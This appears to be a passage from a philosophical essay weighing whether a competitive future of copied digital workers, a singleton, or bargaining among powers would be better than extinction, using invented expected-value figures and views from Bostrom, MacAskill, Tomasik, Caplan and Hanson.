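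It is also unclear how to proceed if we are unsure which view of value is right. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.01 on a view with no limit on value and 80 on each of two views with a limit. If we give the three views equal weight, its average worth is about 53. They reject this way of averaging because the weight of the unlimited view would depend on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought, so anyone using this method would have had to cut that view's weight to less than a billionth of what it was. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give the unlimited view more influence, but lead to different conclusions about which risks are worth taking.

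### Whose potential is lost

Whether humanity has lost its "potential" depends on a choice of values, as Bostrom says, though the word can make the loss sound like a plain fact. Anyone can recognize extinction, but recognizing a flawed realization requires knowing what would have been valuable. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian may consider a future dystopian even if everyone in it lives forever like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because a world designed for pleasure could be far better. Someone concerned mainly with suffering may see no catastrophe in Bostrom's mindless outsourcers.

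*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets an unnecessarily high threshold for existential risk, which puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category. In 2002 he called even the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. A reader who cares more about preventing atrocities than about settling galaxies will rank these disasters differently than he does.

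Bostrom's partial answer is to preserve our ability to recognize value and steer towards it, which doesn't require knowing which future is best. We may be confused about our ultimate aims, and even if humanity could have any future it wished for, we might choose one that only looked good. People who disagree about pleasure and friendship would still share a reason to worry about competition, because it could leave nobody able to steer.

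But Bostrom adds that our values must not become corrupted along the way, and someone must decide which changes count as corruption. If the copied workers later formed a world government, they would regain control over the future, and they might use it to secure more work.

### A loss that nobody regrets

We might lose our values too slowly for anyone to notice. If each round of copying removed 1% of the value that remained, about 10% would be left after 230 rounds. With one round a week, this would take less than four and a half years, and no single week's loss would seem important. The workers at the end might be as fond of their world as we are of ours, and it seems odd to call the loss a catastrophe if nobody alive regretted it.

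Regret is a poor test, however, because extinction leaves nobody to regret it either. People can also lose things without missing them. Only seven of Sophocles' 120 or so plays survive complete, and few people grieve for the others, but it would still be better to have them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their offspring's, until they were highly satisfied with circumstances that were tragically mediocre compared with what was possible.

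The lost plays are more like the end of friendship than like galaxies that nobody ever filled. Someone who agrees with Narveson that we have no reason to create happy people will see no loss in the empty galaxies, but may still think that something went badly wrong when people stopped having friends.

The speed of the change might itself matter. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on loyalty to projects that humanity shares, such as pursuing knowledge, building a more just society and developing artistic traditions. Adams also values the connection between the future and the past. Extinction would end these projects, but if our values were lost gradually, each generation would continue most of what the last one was doing. A person who agrees with Adams therefore has a reason to prefer slow change to a sudden replacement that leads to the same world.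 Someone who compares only the value of the two outcomes would care about the speed only if it affected how much good or bad happened along the way.

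## Whether such a future would be better than extinction

A future that wastes nine tenths of humanity's potential may still be far better than extinction, or it may be worse if the good in it can't make up for the suffering. On the scale where extinction is 0, a judge has to decide whether a competitive future is above or below 0.

Mogensen compares worlds that share our past and differ only in whether humanity dies out by some date. Past suffering therefore doesn't affect the comparison, but every future being that matters morally counts, including animals and digital minds. He quotes Parfit's hope that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", and remarks that "might" is much weaker than "will". The gap is especially wide in a competitive future, where our descendants could have the power to make things good but no one could be in a position to use it.

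### The case that survival is good on average

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018) that survival has positive expected value, meaning that the possible futures, weighted by probability, are good on average. They first consider whether today's world spread across space would be good, and get no clear answer. Most people seem to have lives worth living, most farm animals probably don't, and wild animals vastly outnumber both. Their model gives a positive total if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but a negative one if the square root of that number is used instead. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a person's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a person under the first rule and a hundredth under the second.

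Brauner and Grosse-Holz then compare what future agents will want with what we would want after reflection. The two could be parallel, with future agents valuing what we would value; orthogonal, with future agents caring about things that leave us indifferent; or anti-parallel, with future agents valuing exactly what we would hate. They think the last is very unlikely, because there are countless things to want and few of them are the exact opposite of what we want. For example, an AI that wants only paper clips would be indifferent to people's happiness, not opposed to it.

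Suffering can still arise as a side effect, as it does in factory farms, which exist to produce cheap meat. But, as Shulman also expects, minds built for a task would probably feel much less than minds built to feel, and far more agents would build happy minds on purpose than miserable ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the good in the good futures outweighs the bad in the bad ones. Suppose there is a 30% chance that agents who share our considered values run the future, making it worth 100, and a 70% chance that agents who don't share them run it, making it worth −5. The average is 26.5, so survival looks much better than extinction.

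A competitive future is more like the second kind, and a high average doesn't raise its value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't claim that it does. They expect futures run by selfish or indifferent agents to have a value fairly close to zero, and leave open whether it would be positive or negative. They have answers to the worry that selection will remove concern for others, including Christiano's argument about patience, but they expect parallel values mainly because future agents will be smarter and have more time to reflect. Workers living at subsistence would have very little time to reflect.

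Another argument for survival is that our descendants could decide later, knowing more than we do, whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth fairly little. In an example with made-up numbers, they treat good and indifferent agents as equally likely, and give even odds to a moral view that puts suffering first and a more balanced one. On the first view, settling space is worth −10 with good agents and −100 with indifferent ones. On the balanced view, it is worth 100 and −5. The average is −3.75. Good agents who came to hold the first view would stay at home, changing the −10 to 0 and raising the average to −1.25. The −100 remains because indifferent agents would go anyway. If agents are racing to settle space, even this small gain disappears, since good agents who stayed at home would only leave space to their rivals.

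### Objections to the optimistic case

A critic who answered this argument point by point disputes both its forecast and how it adds up value. Many people who expect a good future also believe, like Yudkowsky, that value needs many ingredients at once. Intense pain alone, however, would make a world terrible, whereas a world of intense but mindless pleasure strikes many people as only mildly good. A future that lacks some of the ingredients may therefore contain little of value but just as much suffering from its side effects. If the bad future in the example above were worth −50 instead of −5, the average would fall from 26.5 to −5.

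The critic also doubts that reflection would help much. Armstrong's point that selection favours a wish to live applies to whole civilizations too, and their members may still think life is worth its pains however carefully they reason. This is a fair reason to discount their approval, but it doesn't show they would be wrong.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also hope that our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere, perhaps among animals on other planets. They assume that future agents would put 40 times as much effort into what we would want as into its opposite. The critic accepts a ratio of at most 10 to 1, and calculates that survival would then cause more suffering than it relieved. Both ratios are guesses, so this part of the dispute gives little reason to favor either side.

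### Two pessimistic estimates

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011; last updated July 2019), Brian Tomasik estimates a chance of about 70% that human or post-human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, or run simulations detailed enough to suffer, for science, entertainment or war planning. Large AI systems might also contain smaller programs that learn from something like pain, and their owners might give profit more weight than pity when deciding whether to use them.

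Tomasik's best argument starts from the fact that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's light. A civilization that captured much more could run vastly more computation than all the animals it might rescue, and unless very little of that computation suffered, total suffering would rise. The argument doesn't require anyone to be cruel, but it does require computation that can suffer, and he doesn't estimate how much of it would.

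Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, lists arguments on both sides, scores each by how strongly it suggests a good or bad future, and combines the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how the total varies with the method of combining scores, not how likely the future is to be good or bad, so the 70% of totals that were negative can't be compared with Tomasik's 70%.

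Some of the scores have an uncertain basis. One of Anthis's arguments is that evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness, but the correction by Groff and Ng leaves this unproven. He lists factory farming both among the harms people cause unintentionally and among those they choose not to end, though he warns readers against counting the same evidence twice. A more useful item on his list is whether the beings who can suffer will also be able to protect themselves. A worker who can leave a bad job has some protection, but a small program that cannot refuse, complain or shut itself down has none. Competition would probably create many such programs if they were cheap.

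None of these writers proposes causing extinction. The death of everyone alive would be horrific, whatever followed. Tomasik urges people who share his worries to compromise with those who want to settle space, and to ask for safeguards against suffering in return. He thinks confrontation would fail and would discredit concern for suffering. Anthis would shift effort from preventing extinction to improving the lives of future beings.

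### How much suffering counts

Tomasik's estimate ignores happiness, so he and Brauner and Grosse-Holz could all be right. A future with 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering adds to the suffering in the universe, yet most people would welcome it. Suppose a judge gives suffering *k* times the weight of happiness. If *H* is total happiness and *S* is total suffering, the future is better than an empty universe when

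*H* > *k* × *S*.

In this example, the future is better than an empty universe if *k* is less than 10. Someone who thinks it takes an hour of joy to offset a minute of equally intense agony has a *k* of 60, and would prefer the empty universe.

On some views, no amount of happiness *H* can make up for the worst suffering. Their supporters ask us to compare a world of flawless, very happy lives with one in which a multitude suffers from birth to death and everyone else has a life barely worth living. For any fixed *k*, the second world is better if it contains enough barely good lives, which many people find impossible to accept. But on these views, a single life of agony would make a galaxy of happy people worse than an empty one, which is also hard to accept.

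Even such a view doesn't automatically favour human extinction. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that anyone who cared only about reducing suffering would have to approve of painlessly killing every human being. Mogensen points out that this argument leaves out other animals, whose suffering would continue without us. Whether human extinction would reduce that suffering depends on what people would otherwise have done to animals, on farms and in the wild.

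Some people hold that good lives add nothing to a world's value while bad ones count against it. Mogensen also argues that, contrary to a common inference, this view doesn't make every future with a few miserable people worse than extinction. Take a world with one person at a welfare of 5, and add two people at 1. On this view, the addition makes the world neither better nor worse. Now suppose one newcomer falls to −1 and the other rises to 5. The gain is twice the loss, so this looks like an improvement. If it is, the original world can't be better than the final one, even though the final one contains a miserable life. The same reasoning also lets neutral lives cancel out good things, so someone who holds this view may be unable to say that survival is better than extinction even if every future life is good.

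### Who would use the resources instead

So far the comparison has been with an empty universe, but extinction might leave room for someone else. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth in the hundreds of millions of years it has left, or a civilization from elsewhere could settle the region we would have settled. If *V* is the value our successors would produce, *p* is the chance that others would use the resources after our extinction, and *R* is the value those others would produce, then

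gain from survival = *V* − *p* × *R*.

Suppose, for illustration, that if we went extinct, there would be a 40% chance that others would produce 15 units of value, an expected value of 6. If our successors would produce 20 units, survival is better than extinction by 14. If they would produce 5, survival is worse by 1, even though their future is better than an empty universe. If they would produce −5 and the others −20, extinction has an expected value of −8, so survival is better by 3, even though our successors' future is worse than an empty universe. A bad future is preferable to extinction only if the others' future would be more than 1/*p* times as bad, where *p* is the chance that they would produce it. When *p* is 40%, that means more than two and a half times as bad.

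Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that if humanity died out, any others who settled space would do worse by our standards, because what we would value after reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain. They think the prospect of being replaced in this way should make pessimists about humanity's future considerably less opposed to our survival, and optimists moderately less keen on it. But the others would start later, perhaps by billions of years, and could reach fewer galaxies, so any harm they did would be smaller.

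Tomasik supposes for the sake of argument that settlement guided by human compassion would cause half as much suffering as settlement by aliens, −0.5 against −1. If compassion were sure to guide it, going ahead would cause less suffering as long as the chance of aliens coming later was above 50%. Competition or a runaway AI might take control from compassionate people, however, and settlement would then be as bad as the aliens'. If *Q* is the chance of that, the aliens' chance of coming has to exceed

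0.5 + 0.5 × *Q*.

With *Q* at one half, the threshold is 75%, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come. If competition has already decided the future, *Q* is 1 and the threshold is 100%, so human compassion is no longer a reason for humans to get there before aliens do.

Competition may shape other civilizations as well. If it made them all about equally good or bad, *R* would equal *V*, and the gain from survival would be (1 − *p*) × *V*. The chance of being replaced would then make it matter less whether we survive, but it could not make a bad future worth having. If an AI caused our extinction, it would probably settle space itself, so *p* would be close to 1 and the judge would be comparing two sets of successors.

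### Testing the copied workers

The table shows the gain from survival if survival leads to the copied workers' world. One unit is a trillion lives at a welfare of 1, and all the figures are invented. The middle row is calculated without the assumption that the workers are conscious.

| Workers | Nobody follows us | 40% chance of others worth 0.5 | 40% chance of others worth −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
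| Happy, at 1 each | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Unfeeling | 0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Miserable, at −1 each | −1 | −1.2 | 0.2 |

A future of happy workers is better than extinction in every column of the table. That would change only if whoever got the resources after extinction were likely to do much better. A future of miserable workers is worse than extinction, except where the resources would otherwise probably go to something more than two and a half times as bad.

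If the workers feel nothing, whether their world is better than extinction depends entirely on who else is there. If nobody else would ever use the resources, the workers' world is no better or worse than an empty one, apart from what happens to the people who own it. Anyone judging it would also have to check the rest of the software, because an economy whose workers feel nothing could still run simulations or learning programs that suffer.

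A positive average wouldn't convince everyone that such a future is better than extinction. If one worker in a thousand had a welfare of −100 and the rest had a welfare of 1, the average would still be about 0.9 if suffering and happiness counted equally. It would fall to about zero if suffering counted ten times as much. Anyone who thinks happiness can never outweigh agony would prefer an empty universe, even though 999 of every thousand workers would be glad to be alive.

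## Competition compared with a single order that fixes its values

The usual remedy for a competitive future is a singleton, which could set the world's direction because it would have no rivals. It might give most of the universe to people who live full lives, or it might make a tyranny or a moral mistake permanent. Whether it is better than competition depends on how likely and how good or bad each of these outcomes is.

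### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could steer evolution

If competition would otherwise eliminate eudaimonic agents, Bostrom sees two ways to save them: stop fitter rivals from arising, or change the conditions so that eudaimonic agents are the fittest. He doubts that anyone could stop the rivals from arising, because minds change as they learn and as they borrow modules from each other. Some people alive today would happily give up leisure in order to multiply, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

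Changing the conditions is more promising, because laws already affect who prospers. Bostrom thinks a ban on outsourcing mental work would cost too much, so he would tax it and subsidize eudaimonic minds. Suppose two kinds of digital worker each cost 10 a day to run. A single-minded worker produces 12 a day, and a sociable worker, who keeps her evenings for friends, produces 10. Employers will copy only the single-minded workers, who each bring a profit of 2. A tax of 1 on each single-minded worker and a subsidy of 1.5 for each sociable one would change the profits to 1 and 1.5, so employers would prefer the sociable workers. The tax covers the subsidy only while at least three in five workers are single-minded, so other taxpayers would eventually have to contribute.

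Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that eudaimonic agents could pay for their own way of life without a subsidy. More productive rivals might rob them, or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Their descendants might lose interest in play and love faster than converts replaced them. And even if a million people wanted such lives to exist in the far future, each might spend their money on something else because one contribution would make no difference.

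Only a power without rivals could keep these taxes, because a country that adopted them alone would fall behind. Suppose two powers start out equal. One's economy doubles every four weeks, while the other's, slowed by the taxes, doubles every five. After a year the taxing power has about 14% of their combined economy, and after two years less than 3%. Bostrom argues that selection would then act on whole powers, and that the taxing power would shrink, disappear or drop its policy. Its leaders might drop the policy early, because they could foresee the decline.

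Bostrom's claim is less drastic than it sounds, because he uses "singleton" broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere hold and enforce. It need not control most of life. Assadi treats strong coordination among many powers as an alternative to world government, but Bostrom would count a sufficiently stable alliance as a singleton. Assadi accepts that the boundary between coordination and government may be fuzzy, and is unsure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation.

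### Tyranny without neighbours

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian order could rule the whole world and last. The main totalitarian regimes of the past were short-lived or became milder. In extracts at Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that life in China became fairly normal after Mao died. He asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky.

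Caplan thinks a regime lasts only if each generation of leaders stays committed to it. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall behind, and those influences weaken their commitment. A world government would not face this choice. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan argues that it could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it more stable, because "Avoid all change" is easier to follow than a rule that requires leaders to work out which changes are dangerous. Assadi adds that leaders who did not age could stay in power indefinitely.

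According to Econlib (2008), Caplan sees a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. The figure combines the chance that a world government forms in that time with the chance that it becomes a lasting tyranny. If the chance of one forming is 20%, Caplan's figure implies a one in four chance that it would become a lasting tyranny, compared with one in ten if the chance of one forming is 50%.

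One reader of the Econlib extracts argued that a planned world federation would be fairly safe, because a would-be dictator needs a foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers. Another replied that governments already disregard written limits on their power, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Both points are reasonable, since having no other countries would remove a common excuse for tyranny and also the main means of escaping it.

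### Whether a world without rivals would decay

In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson observes that some systems keep improving while others decay. Biospheres and industries with many firms accumulate innovations, but individual organisms age and die, and older firms grow more slowly. As programmers add features to a large piece of software, its parts depend more on each other, until changing it takes so much work that people replace the whole thing. Legal systems become tangled similarly, though a ruler may simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Empires rise and then fall. Hanson asks which group a world government would belong to, and whether keeping it simple, with few connections between its parts, would be enough to prevent decay.

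Hanson leaves these questions open, and his examples don't settle them, though they do suggest that renewal often comes from replacement. A declining firm loses customers to a new one, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. The examples are weaker evidence of how fast such a government would decline. Research that Hanson cites finds that old firms are no more likely to die than young ones, although a later paper he added to the post suggests that ancient states weakened with age.

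Decay is also a poor measure of moral worth. A world that had stopped inventing things might still be full of friendship and music, and an inefficient tyranny might do less harm than an efficient one. Hanson later wrote in *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that he had missed the most worrying scenario, a competent world government with bad values. In another post there, he points out that even a harmful world government could easily preserve itself, since it would face no outside threats.

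### What ending competition would leave in place

Suffering could continue even if competition between powers ended. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, holds that Darwinian competition ultimately caused all suffering, because it produced minds that learn from pain. But a government without rivals could still run the simulations and learning programs that make him wary of settling space. He thinks suffering is important for rapid learning, so it might persist without competition, though there would be less pressure to learn as fast as possible. He is more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but expects it to be far from ideal.

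He also notes that competition continues inside larger units. Cells in a body mostly follow shared instructions, but citizens of a state compete in markets, in politics and for status. If a singleton let employers decide which workers to copy, selection among workers would continue. The copied workers could therefore exist under a world government that had the power to change their lives but never used it.

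### How likely a good singleton has to be

We can compare a singleton with competition on the scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100. Let *G* be the worth of a good singleton, *B* the worth of a bad one, *C* the worth of competition and *p* the chance that the singleton is good. The singleton is the better bet on average when

*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *B* > *C*,

which is the same as

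*p* > (*C* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*).

If a good singleton is worth 100, a bad one −10 and competition 20, the threshold is 30/110, or about 27%. The table shows how the threshold changes with other figures, all of them invented.

| Worth of competition | Threshold if a bad singleton is worth −10 | Threshold if a bad singleton is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 14% | 52.5% |
| −5 | 4.5% | 47.5% |

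When a bad singleton is only slightly worse than extinction, the judge's view of competition matters a great deal. Lowering the worth of the copied workers' world from 20 to 5 roughly halves the chance of a good outcome that the judge would require before preferring a singleton. When a bad singleton is worth −100, the same change lowers the required chance by only 7.5 percentage points. Even if the workers were miserable enough to put competition at −5, the singleton would still need nearly an even chance of being good. A judge who fears an extremely cruel tyranny should therefore spend less effort measuring the workers' happiness and more estimating how likely and how bad the tyranny would be.

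These figures treat a singleton as permanent. Assadi points out that a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of Earth's habitable future. If good and bad singletons were equally likely to break up immediately and give way to competition, the threshold would stay the same, because in those cases the judge would get competition either way. But if half of all good singletons broke up early and every bad one lasted, a good singleton would be worth 60 on average, and the threshold would rise from 27% to 43%. Caplan's argument gives some reason to expect bad singletons to last longer, since rulers who forbid all change may keep power longer than rulers who allow it. Decay could also raise the threshold, to 50% if it halved the worth of a good singleton and left that of a bad one unchanged.

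### Moral error and the value of variety

A singleton could be bad even if its founders were kind and careful, because they might be wrong about, for example, whether digital minds can suffer. Forethought lists early lock-in among the things that could prevent a great future even if later generations had the right values, because those generations could no longer act on them.

Bostrom replies that a singleton could allow novelty and experiment, since it could always intervene later to protect its constitution. But the measures that protect the constitution from a takeover may also make its mistakes harder to correct. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a singleton could keep distant colonies loyal by giving every settler a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. Such settlers would be unlikely to campaign against a law that turned out to be wrong.

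A world government that could revise its values might do much better. Suppose a bad government has a 2% chance of becoming good in each century, and a good one has a 1% chance of becoming bad. In the long run it will be good two thirds of the time, however it started, and with the figures above it will be worth about 63 on average. A government that fixed its values at the start, with a 30% chance of having chosen well, would be worth 23 on average. But bad governments tend to suppress reform. If a bad one had only a 0.1% chance of improving in each century, the revisable government would be good just one eleventh of the time and would be worth 0 on average. The ability to revise values therefore helps only if the people who would correct a mistake keep enough influence to do so.

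Having many powers also makes a total loss of value less likely. Forethought notes that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the correct moral view. Suppose each power has a one in ten chance of finding that view, independently of the others, and that only those who find it create any value. A single ruler then has a 90% chance of creating nothing, while the chance that twenty equal powers all fail is only 12%. The average result is still the same in both cases, a tenth of what was possible, because each of the twenty powers controls only a twentieth of the resources.

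It also makes great cruelty more likely to occur somewhere. If each of the twenty powers had an independent 5% chance of running its territory with great cruelty, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%, though each would control only a twentieth of the whole.

This insurance works only if the powers stay different from one another. Twenty governments that all relied on the same AI advisers might make the same mistake. Unrestrained competition might also eliminate every way of life except the one that grew fastest, leaving no more variety than under a singleton.

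### Agreement and defence

Several powers might stop the race between them without merging. One of Assadi's examples is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which prevented overfishing in the 1970s without outside enforcement. The fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, and the fishers monitored each other. Governments have also cooperated to limit the use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

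Agreement is harder when the parties can't bind themselves. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and settle the dispute by giving it 60% of the contested resources. The added resources make that country stronger, so it may soon demand more. Assadi considers two solutions: each side could deposit money that it would lose by cheating, or they could build machines together to enforce the treaty. He warns that one side might secretly sabotage the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write innocent-looking code that would falsely confirm that a country was dismantling real nuclear weapons. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon.

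Mistakes in an unbreakable treaty would last as long as a singleton's. But the parties would need to agree only on which ways of competing to ban, such as deleting workers' interests outside work, and could otherwise keep their different values.

Powers that could defend themselves easily would not need a treaty. Before farming peoples had ships that could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there kept a way of life that farmers had displaced on the mainland. Assadi notes that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years, which could protect their inhabitants in the same way. But strong defences would protect a ruler who tortured his subjects just as well.

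### Bargaining between value systems

Groups that can't agree about what is good may still be able to trade. Forethought considers this the most likely route to a future that achieves most of the possible value. In one example, most people want a pleasant society by common-sense standards, and a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. This could work even if the minority began with 1% of the resources, as long as the majority cared little about distant galaxies.

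Two groups can also create something they both value. For example, a group that cares only about bliss and one that cares mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings who have both. If each group thinks these beings are 90% as good as its own ideal, each would get 90% of the value it would get from a monopoly, compared with the 50% Shulman thought it could get from an even split.

Trade helps less when both groups want as much as possible of different things. Forethought imagines two people, Annie and Bob, who both value worship but have different gods. No act of worship honours both gods, so Annie and Bob may each gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than by trading with each other.

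Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Suppose people use 2% of all resources to carry out such threats, and each unit does 50 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. Even if the other 98% is all used well, it produces 98 units of good while the threats do 100 units of harm, so the future is slightly worse than extinction. People with the correct moral view might also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do. Forethought is not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

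Majority rule could also cause a loss if most people voted to ban something they had little use for but a minority valued highly. The timing of a bargain matters too, because people who still lack comforts might be satisfied with a small share of the universe but may ask for much more once they are very rich.

Despite these obstacles, the arguments about compromise and moral convergence made MacAskill more optimistic. He raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it might be to 5–10%. Successful bargaining would also make a singleton less attractive. If bargaining raised the worth of a world with many powers from 20 to 40, and a bad singleton was worth −10, a singleton would need a 45% chance of being good, instead of 27%, to match that world's expected value. If threats lowered that world's worth to −5, a 4.5% chance would be enough.

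The copied workers would have little to bargain with, since they have no savings, and they would be unlikely to ask for more than work. But others could bargain for them. Forethought expects that a minority who cared about digital minds could improve their welfare considerably if it was cheap to do so. If free evenings for all trillion workers cost 10% of the world's output, a group that controlled 1% of output could buy them for a tenth of the workers. If the workers also had an anxiety that made no difference to their work, the same group could probably afford to remove it from all of them.
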